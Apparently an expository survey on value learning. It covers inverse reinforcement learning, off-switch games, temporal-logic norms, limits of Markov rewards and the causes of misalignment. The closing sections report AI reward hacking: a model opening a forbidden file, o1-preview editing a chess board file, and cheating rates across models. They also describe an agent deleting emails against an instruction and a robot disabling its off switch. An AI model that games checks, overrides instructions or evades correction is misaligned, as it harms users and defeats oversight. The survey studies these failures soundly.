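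Even in common situations, a person's choices may not reveal all their preferences. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) consider someone who always chooses option a over b and c. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits this behaviour, however it ranks b and c. If a man always drinks coffee, for example, a robot cannot infer from his choices whether to bring him tea or cocoa when the coffee runs out.

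Arnold and colleagues add that even a system that had been shown the right behaviour in every situation would learn what to do but not why. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar criticism of IRL with the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated. A system that records only how much she values vaccination has no link between being vaccinated and being free of flu, so it cannot infer that she values being free of flu. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will avoid a colleague with a cough. A designer could add infection to the model and let the system attach the reward to that, but the designer would then be supplying the reason for her vaccination.

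### Teaching instead of watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that observing people's ordinary behaviour is an inefficient way to learn what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot share a reward that depends on a number θ, which only the person knows. The person can therefore sometimes increase the total reward by choosing a slightly worse action that gives the robot more information about θ.

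In their example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will guess that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own.

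Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with ordinary demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Teaching did better on every measure. In one example, the ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location, while the teacher also visited another good area. The teachers were algorithms that knew their own reward function exactly and knew how the robot learned. Most people could not meet both conditions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to compute solutions, which also allowed them to relax the assumption that the person is rational. The robot still needs some model of how the person's actions relate to what she wants.

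### A reason to accept correction

No teacher can prepare a robot for every situation, so it will sometimes have to act on a guess. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let the person stop it.

Suppose the household robot is about to throw out a cupboard full of old letters. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the man wants them gone, in which case the act is worth +10 to him, and a probability of 0.4 that he treasures them, in which case it is worth −10. The robot's goal is to do what is best for him, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or tell him its plan and wait:

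- acting at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting, if he knows what he wants and stops the robot only when it is wrong: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting. The robot gains from the man's veto because it uses his decision as information about its goal. A robot with a fixed objective, such as emptying a cupboard, would have no use for that information and would treat him as an obstacle.

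The advantage of waiting depends on the man's judgement. If he makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act at once when e is above 0.4. Acting at once is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the man wants the letters gone. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 − 10e, so the robot will act without waiting for him if it thinks he errs more than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks the man is less likely to be wrong than it is. An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

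Waiting must also reduce the payoff only slightly. If interrupting the man reduced it by more than 4, the robot would do better to go ahead. And he must be the only source of information about what he wants. Otherwise, the robot might disable its switch, learn what he wants another way and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examined a further assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. In the main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Both receive the same payoff if the code runs, and 0 if it does not.

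| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and she cannot tell which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Their average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. If it could tell her everything it had observed, it could leave every decision to her. Giving a person only some of the missing information is a less reliable remedy. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the machine should defer less when the person has more information.

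The woman gets a better result on average when the assistant does not ask, but she loses the chance to object. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether people want good results from a machine or control over it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as a game between a person and an assisting machine. It requires control, meaning that the machine should neither block its own shutdown nor force it.

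The off-switch game also assumes an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The robot takes the man's veto as a sign that he does not want his letters thrown out. If it thought he was anti-rational, it would take the same veto as a sign that he wants them thrown out. The designers have to rule out this second interpretation in advance, because his behaviour is consistent with both.

### Learning explicit value systems

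Arnold and colleagues also objected that IRL provides no values or rules that people could find inside the system and change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues designed a method that provides such values. They start with a list of named values and have experts judge how much better one course of action serves each value than another. From these comparisons, they learn a separate reward function for each value. They then apply IRL to an agent's behaviour to estimate how much weight the agent gives each value. They call the result a value system.

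Suppose a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are (2 × −1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city route and (2 × −2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. Someone who saw only the choice might think the driver cared more about sustainability.

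Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and proximity (saving as many lives as possible), the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. The results were less exact for drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads. The weights below are for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

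| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences between routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes in every case, even where the weights were wrong. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so we cannot tell from a driver's routes which of the two the driver cares about. The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, but on average this driver's routes scored almost exactly the same on all three values as those of the driver who weighted the values equally. A system that used the learned weights to explain the last driver's route would cite a concern for sustainability that the driver does not have.

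This work answers part of the 2017 objection, because people can read the weights and change them. But the method infers only the weights from behaviour. The designers choose the values, assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by them, and assume that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Nobody has yet tested the method on records of real people making sequences of decisions.

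Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) rely even less on observation in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that rewards learned from behaviour may only separate the best conduct from the rest. They ask each member of a society which of two courses of action they prefer and which better serves each named value. Their method then groups members who weight the values similarly and learns a policy for each group.

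Researchers who learn value systems now agree with Arnold and colleagues that a machine's values should be explicit, and they no longer expect to get them from behaviour alone. It is still disputed whether weights on values can replace norms. In a weighted sum, enough of one value can make up for a loss of any other that has a finite weight, so no action is strictly forbidden. The method for individual agents also has no explicit norms and includes only their effects, such as the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation. A driver who cared only about efficiency would treat a speed limit as the agent in ShopWorld treats the rule against theft, and break it whenever the expected fine was low enough.

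## Why some norms do not fit a reward function

A speed limit concerns what a driver is doing now, so a designer can attach a penalty to each moment of speeding. Many other norms depend on what happened earlier. A guest may open someone's letter only if the owner has given permission, and a man owes his neighbour money only if he has not already paid. The usual reward function, R(s, a, s′), cannot depend on these facts unless the designer has included them in the state. Arnold and colleagues regard this as a separate fault of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which would remain even if every demonstrator behaved perfectly.

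*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes an agent on a grid that earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. When the agent enters the office, its position is the same whether or not it went to the coffee machine first, so position alone cannot determine the reward. If the state contains only the agent's position, this is not a Markov reward, which would depend only on the latest step.

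### A language for order in time

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). It then adds operators for time, including these four.

| Operator | Written | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
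| Next | X p | p holds at the next step | X closed: the door is closed at the next step |
| Always | G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬spill: the robot never spills |
| Eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later step | F delivered: the coffee arrives at some point |
| Until | p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds until then | ¬enter U invited: the robot stays out until someone invites it in |

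"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because the second event has to happen. If nobody ever invites the robot in, the last example is false, even if the robot waits outside forever.

Operators can be nested. In a game that appears in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), an agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava:

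¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U (pick ∧ (¬lava U door))))

The formula requires the agent to reach the egg, then the pickaxe, and then the door, avoiding lava along the way. A snapshot of the game shows where the agent is but not which items it has already visited, so it cannot settle whether the agent followed this order. The formula can express the order because it is true or false of a whole sequence of moments.

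### Two norms and a hallway

Arnold and colleagues prove their point with an example that has three states and two norms. They label everything with letters, but one can picture a robot that carries things between a kitchen and a bedroom, both of which open only onto a hall.

- Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it must go to the hall next and then to the bedroom: G(kitchen → X(hall ∧ X bedroom)).
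- Whenever the robot is in the bedroom, it must go to the hall next and then not to the bedroom: G(bedroom → X(hall ∧ X ¬bedroom)).

A robot that follows both norms goes from the kitchen through the hall to the bedroom and back, repeatedly. In the hall, the right action alternates between going to the bedroom and going to the kitchen. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot alternate, because the hall is the same state each time.

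Arnold and colleagues conclude that such a policy will be wrong half the time. That is correct if one tests the policy at each visit to the hall on the correct route. A robot that follows its own policy can do worse. If it always turns towards the bedroom, it is right the first time and wrong every time after that, because it then always arrives from the bedroom. If it always turns towards the kitchen, it is wrong every time. If it chooses the bedroom at random with probability q, it is right on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of its visits in the long run, which is never more than half.

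The step from policies to rewards uses a standard theorem about Markov decision processes:

1. For any reward function over these states and actions, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the hall.
2. Every policy that always takes the same action in the hall breaks the norms.
3. Therefore no reward function makes keeping the norms better than every way of breaking them.

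A designer could reward the robot equally for both directions, which would make alternating one of the best policies, but always turning towards the kitchen would be just as good. More demonstrations would not help an IRL system, because any reward that makes alternating one of the best policies also makes some norm-breaking policy equally good.

### The care robot

A year later, the same three researchers tested a more realistic norm in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018). They simulated a robot that looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. Otherwise the person gives no signal, and the last one still applies.

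In words, the norm is: after the person gives consent, provide care until the person withdraws it, and after the person withdraws consent, provide no care until the person gives it again. In temporal logic, with shorter names for the propositions, it is:

G((given → ((X care) U withdrawn)) ∧ (withdrawn → ((¬X care) U given)))

"Next" appears because the proposition "care" records what the robot did at the previous step, so a response to a signal shows up one step later. There are six states because "care" can be true or false, and the person can give consent, withdraw it or do neither.

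A planning program using the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard implementation of Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm inferred a reward function and a policy from these demonstrations, and the researchers ran this policy for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. They repeated the procedure 500 times. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

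Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this failure to missing memory, because the state does not include the person's current preference. But the state does include the robot's last action, which can serve as a reminder. The policy "obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise do what you did last time" uses only the present state, and it always follows the norm from the first signal onwards. There is also a reward that makes this policy the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a designer can do this for any policy with one fixed action per state, by giving a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other.

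A more likely cause is the form of reward that the researchers allowed. Their program could assign a reward to each of the six states but not to actions. The robot's action affects only the "care" entry in the next state, while chance determines the signals. With such a reward, the same action is best in every state, so the robot should either always give care or never give it. Each of these policies is wrong about half the time on average, which is consistent with the results. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against reward functions than the hallway, where the reward could also depend on actions.

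The consent norm requires more memory once the robot makes a mistake. Suppose the person withdraws consent and the robot gives care anyway. At the next step, the state shows care and no signal, just as it would if the robot had permission. A robot that repeats its last action will keep giving unwanted care until the next signal. Similarly, a robot that stops to recharge would not resume care afterward, even if it still had permission.

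### "Add it to the state"

An advocate of IRL has an obvious answer, which is to add the person's current preference to the state. There would then be eight states instead of six, since a signal already reveals the preference and the addition matters only when there is none. An ordinary reward could penalise every step on which the robot's action and the person's preference disagree. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but they ask how anyone would know what to add for a norm that the system has yet to learn. They consider three possibilities:

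1. The designers foresee every relevant fact about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues think that this is virtually the same as knowing the norm, in which case nobody needs IRL.
2. The state contains everything that has ever happened. The robot would then never be in the same state twice, and the number of states would be infinite.
3. The system adds the necessary memory as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that norm inference, their own method for learning norms from behaviour, already does this. They accept that other mechanisms could do it too, such as the hidden states of a recurrent neural network, but warn that people might be unable to interpret these.

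The first reply goes too far, because a designer can know that consent matters without knowing the norm about it. A record of the last signal would be equally useful for learning whether care should continue when a person who consented falls asleep, or whether a relative may consent on the person's behalf. Kasenberg and colleagues' method also depends on some foresight because, as they acknowledge, someone has to supply propositions such as "given" before the method can use them. The reply is more convincing for a robot that does many jobs among many people, because a designer would struggle to list in advance every promise, apology or earlier refusal that might matter.

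The second reply applies to a system that treats each history as unrelated to every other, and is weaker against one that can generalise between similar histories. The third largely concedes the point about rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) discusses reward machines, small automata that store just enough of the history to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use. In the hallway, such a machine would need to store only which room the robot was in last.

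So the objection refutes the claim that rewards cannot represent these norms at all. It does not settle who decides what the system should remember, or whether people can read that memory afterwards.

### What a Markov reward can express

Later work went beyond these individual examples and proved general theorems. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

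Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot serves a man who wants coffee either in the morning or in the evening, and tea at the other time. The robot's state includes the time of day but not what he drank earlier. Let the rewards be *a* for morning coffee, *b* for morning tea, *c* for evening coffee and *d* for evening tea.

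| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Tea | a + d | Yes |
| Tea | Coffee | b + c | Yes |
| Coffee | Coffee | a + c | No |
| Tea | Tea | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the evening's rewards makes no difference.

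This limitation differs from the one in the hallway because neither acceptable policy needs memory. A reward could easily single out one of them, but no reward can make both acceptable and the other two unacceptable. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason, since any reward that makes going north and going east equally good also makes mixing them acceptable.

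Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward function could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the designer must know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

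*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identified the assumption that separates history-dependent rewards from Markov rewards. If preferences between histories satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, each history h has a utility u(h). One can then reward each step t with the utility it adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h), but this reward may depend on everything in h. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step in front of two histories can weaken or remove the preference between them but cannot reverse it. The strength of the preference is multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

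Care is better than no care after the person gives consent, and worse after the person withdraws it. This reversal explains how the care robot can follow the norm with a memoryless policy even though no Markov reward over its six states ranks all histories correctly, including those in which the robot has already made a mistake.

One of the four standard axioms, which requires a preference or exact indifference between any two outcomes, is open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this rules out values that people cannot compare, and recommends considering other ways of describing an agent's goals.

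### Priorities, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate studied three classes of task that are common in practice. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one first, because a learning system in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy.

In multi-objective tasks, the agent has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities, such as "compare policies on safety first, and on speed only if they are equally safe", and thresholds, such as "be as fast as possible, provided that safety stays above a set level". With a strict priority, a large enough weight on safety may still make the right policy best in a known environment, but it will misrank some of the others, because extra speed can make up for a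 small enough loss of safety. Norms often set priorities or thresholds like these, so weights on values cannot fully replace them.

In risk-sensitive tasks, more than the average reward matters. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The computer scientist David Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward signal can represent such preferences, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by a change of scale and a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious by writing a second reward whose total is a curved function of the first, except in an environment that branches like a tree, where only one path leads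 to each state and the state therefore reveals the whole history.

Modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", depend on what the agent could do. The agent need not go back, but it must not cut off its way back. A designer who knew which states allow a return could write a suitable reward for any one environment. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works for a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

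Linear temporal logic cannot express this last kind of task either, because its formulas concern only what actually happens. Each formula is also either true or false of a given history, so a single formula cannot rank no spills above one spill and one spill above two. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective and found that temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot. The most expressive methods could express every task that the methods ranked below them could, but the researchers suspected that nobody could optimise these in general. These findings support combining logic with rewards, as Arnold and colleagues prefer, more than replacing one with the other.

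### Language models and the missing memory

A language model reads the conversation so far before it writes each answer. If a person withdrew consent ten messages ago, the withdrawal is in the transcript. The state is therefore the whole history, which Kasenberg and colleagues considered unworkable because it never repeats. Transcripts rarely repeat either, but language models generalise from similar ones. The reward models that developers use in training can also use the preceding conversation, so the hallway argument does not apply to them, and "exactly one coffee a day" becomes easy to reward. Reading the transcript still does not turn a strict priority into a weighted sum or reveal what is possible in an unfamiliar environment.

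A system that has the relevant history may still use it incorrectly. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of "write", "read" and "ignore" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the network must repeat the digit that followed the latest "write". If 1 stands for consent and 0 for its withdrawal, this is the care robot's memory task.

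The training strings had 512 symbols, and about 80% of their instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues found that the transformers made sporadic errors both on strings with many more "ignore" instructions and on strings with many fewer. The best remedies reduced the errors about tenfold but never to zero. A single-layer recurrent network, an older design, made no errors in any of 100 runs after training on a twentieth as many samples. The main transformer had only 19 million parameters, so we can infer little about current models from its error rate. But Liu and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models with around ten billion parameters, which made rare errors too, and more often as the text grew longer.

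Temporal logic helps explain why the task is harder than it looks. Stated in terms of the past, the condition for giving care is "no withdrawal since consent". The operator "since" is the backward-looking counterpart of "until", and *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines both. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes the outputs of transformers with a weaker logic, whose only operator for time means "at some earlier position". That logic cannot express the condition that a string ends in a particular symbol, so if the only symbols are "given" and "withdrawn", it cannot express that the latest signal was "given". Knowing that consent occurred at some point is not enough, because a withdrawal may have followed. Practical transformers usually also receive information about each word's position,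 which can help them find the latest signal.

An agent can also lose part of its transcript. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to", or ¬act U told in temporal logic. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software compresses earlier material to make room for more, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

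Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into a separate memory file, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This is the "add it to the state" remedy again, and it depends on someone or something recognising in advance which part of the past will matter.

Yue can read the sentence in the file, but she cannot tell from it how the model will apply it. The care robot's formula is easier to check. A reader can notice that if a person withdraws consent and then collapses, the robot will not help, because it must wait for a new signal. The reader can then add an exception for emergencies. If a language model had the same instruction in its transcript, a reviewer would have to test it on many emergencies to find out whether it makes that exception, and test it again after any attempt to correct it.

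## How value misalignment leads to the main AI safety concerns

Many of the dangers that AI safety researchers study begin when a system pursues goals that leave out something its designers cared about. For example, a care robot may detect that a person has collapsed and be strong enough to help, but still wait for a new signal of consent. The robot is doing what its designers wrote, so the failure lies in its goals rather than in a malfunction or a lack of ability.

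### Telling misalignment from other faults

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI system misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Read strictly, this definition covers almost every system, since no reward function captures all of anyone's welfare. A more useful question is how far a system's objective departs from people's values and how much harm results. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* also counts a system as misaligned if it achieves its goals in ways that society finds unethical or dishonest.

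Other faults can cause the same harm. Suppose a household robot looks after an elderly man's heart tablets, and one evening he takes the wrong dose.

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The robot dropped a tablet under the bed | Better control of its gripper |
| False belief | The robot gave him a second dose because his daughter forgot to log the first | An accurate log |
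| Faulty equipment | The dispenser jammed and released two tablets | A new dispenser |
| Misuse | His nephew told the robot to withhold the tablets, and it obeyed | Limits on whose orders it follows |
| Misalignment | The robot earns reward for each dose logged as taken, so it logged one that he never swallowed | A different objective |

We can tell these apart by imagining the same robot with perfect skill, correct information and working parts. The first three faults disappear, but the robot rewarded for log entries will still falsify them, perhaps more cleverly. The nephew's case is harder to classify, because the robot is aligned with him and misaligned with his uncle. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation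 against the user's instructions.

The wrong dose alone does not show what caused it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that the models that cheated on its tasks had not misunderstood them, since they showed they knew users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven rejected designs, the model wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Other cases are less clear. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models often described their rule-breaking as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

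### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The principal may be a shareholder who relies on a manager, or anyone on whose behalf an AI system acts or whose interests it should serve. LaCroix locates misalignment along three axes: objectives, information and principals.

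The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal goal matches the real one. Police forces that use predictive software want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. If two districts have equal crime but officers have patrolled one twice as often, that district may show twice as many arrests. The software then sends more patrols there, and they make more arrests.

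The information axis concerns what people can find out about the system. They may be unable to verify its results, observe how it reached them, or learn what it is like before deploying it. For example, a hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' records cannot check every summary or trace how the network chose what to leave out, and the model may behave differently on the hospital's own records than it did in the demonstration.

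The principals axis concerns whose goals count. A system can serve the company that runs it while harming the public. The people most affected by predictive policing have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems grow more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was a comparatively easy case because its target was narrow and few people had conflicting interests in it.

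Improvement along one axis does not guarantee improvement along another. LaCroix argues that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail if nobody can monitor or verify what it does. Even if the system is aligned, the hospital has to decide whether to rely on the summaries, and an objective it cannot check gives it no reason to. An unchecked system may also drift from its objective in unfamiliar cases.

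### What happens to a value that the objective omits

Suppose a robot has 100 hours a month to divide between housework (a hours) and keeping the man company (b hours). His welfare is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The designers can measure housework easily, and they tell the robot to increase only a.

| Hours of housework | Hours of company | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
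| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the robot starts with 10 hours of housework, its first changes make the man better off, and designers who judged it by those results would be pleased. But it keeps adding housework after his welfare has peaked, and ends at 100 hours, where his welfare is 10. It spends less time keeping him company only because that takes up hours it could spend on housework.

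*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this result is general. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The proof assumes that attributes compete for limited resources and that the objective always rises with each attribute it includes.

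Their main theorem gives conditions under which the losses have no limit:

- People care about every attribute, but the objective mentions only some of them and never changes.
- The system keeps optimising until it has raised its objective as far as possible.
- For any level of welfare, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. In other words, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
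- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The robot's month does not meet the last condition, since hours of company cannot go below zero. The omitted attribute would have to be able to keep getting worse, as savings can when they turn into debt. The third condition excludes cases in which one good always makes up for another. If the man's welfare were a + b, it would be 100 however the hours were divided, and the omission would do no harm. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it cannot be used to predict how soon the damage begins.

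Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute omitted from its objective. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but the system would have to protect things its designers have not listed. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it names whatever they currently care about most. In the example, they would ask for more housework at 10 hours and stop the robot at 50. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, a concern about speed that Wiener raised in 1960. The robot must also let people revise its objective.

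### Gaming the measure

Reward hacking, or gaming the measure, means getting a high score without doing the work that the score should reflect. It results from a mismatch between a goal and its measure. For example, designers who cannot measure the quality of care reward the robot for log entries instead. During training, the robot finds a way to produce entries without giving tablets. This scores at least as well for less effort, so reinforcement learning makes it more frequent. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter this problem as they use reinforcement learning to train language models for complex tasks such as software development.

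TIME reported an early example in February 2025. Palisade Research told seven models to beat a chess program far stronger than any of them. When OpenAI's o1-preview was losing, it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

Phan and colleagues built a broader test with ten categories of work, including mathematics, writing, biology and software. In most of them, the assignment makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, but a planted clue leads to the answer. Deliberately seeking out or using that answer counts as cheating, but merely noticing the clue does not. For instance, an agent in a geography tournament must work out where someone took a photograph, and a file on the computer contains the coordinates. Overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok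 4.7.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published AI models' cheating rates across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
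| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5's rates were far below those of the other two in both tests, but the rates themselves depend on the scenarios. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations, although it developed 12 of the tracker's new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests.

AISI found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. By contrast, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found.

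Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists results in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the designer likely intended. Phan and colleagues found that reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

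### Side effects

A system causes a side effect when it damages something that is not in its objective. The housework example shows how this happens, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same model to a social media feed. The feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, and because attention is finite, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and quality of engagement in the objective.

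Suppose the feed starts at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the other two attributes, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four may reach 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar eventual decline whichever two attributes the designers choose. They link real feeds' reliance on engagement to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

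Side effects are harder to count than cheating because a tester has to know in advance which of the things left out of the system's objective to watch. Much of the recent evidence therefore comes from accidents, such as the break-ins during tests in 2026, in which AI agents harmed other companies while pursuing their assigned tasks.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

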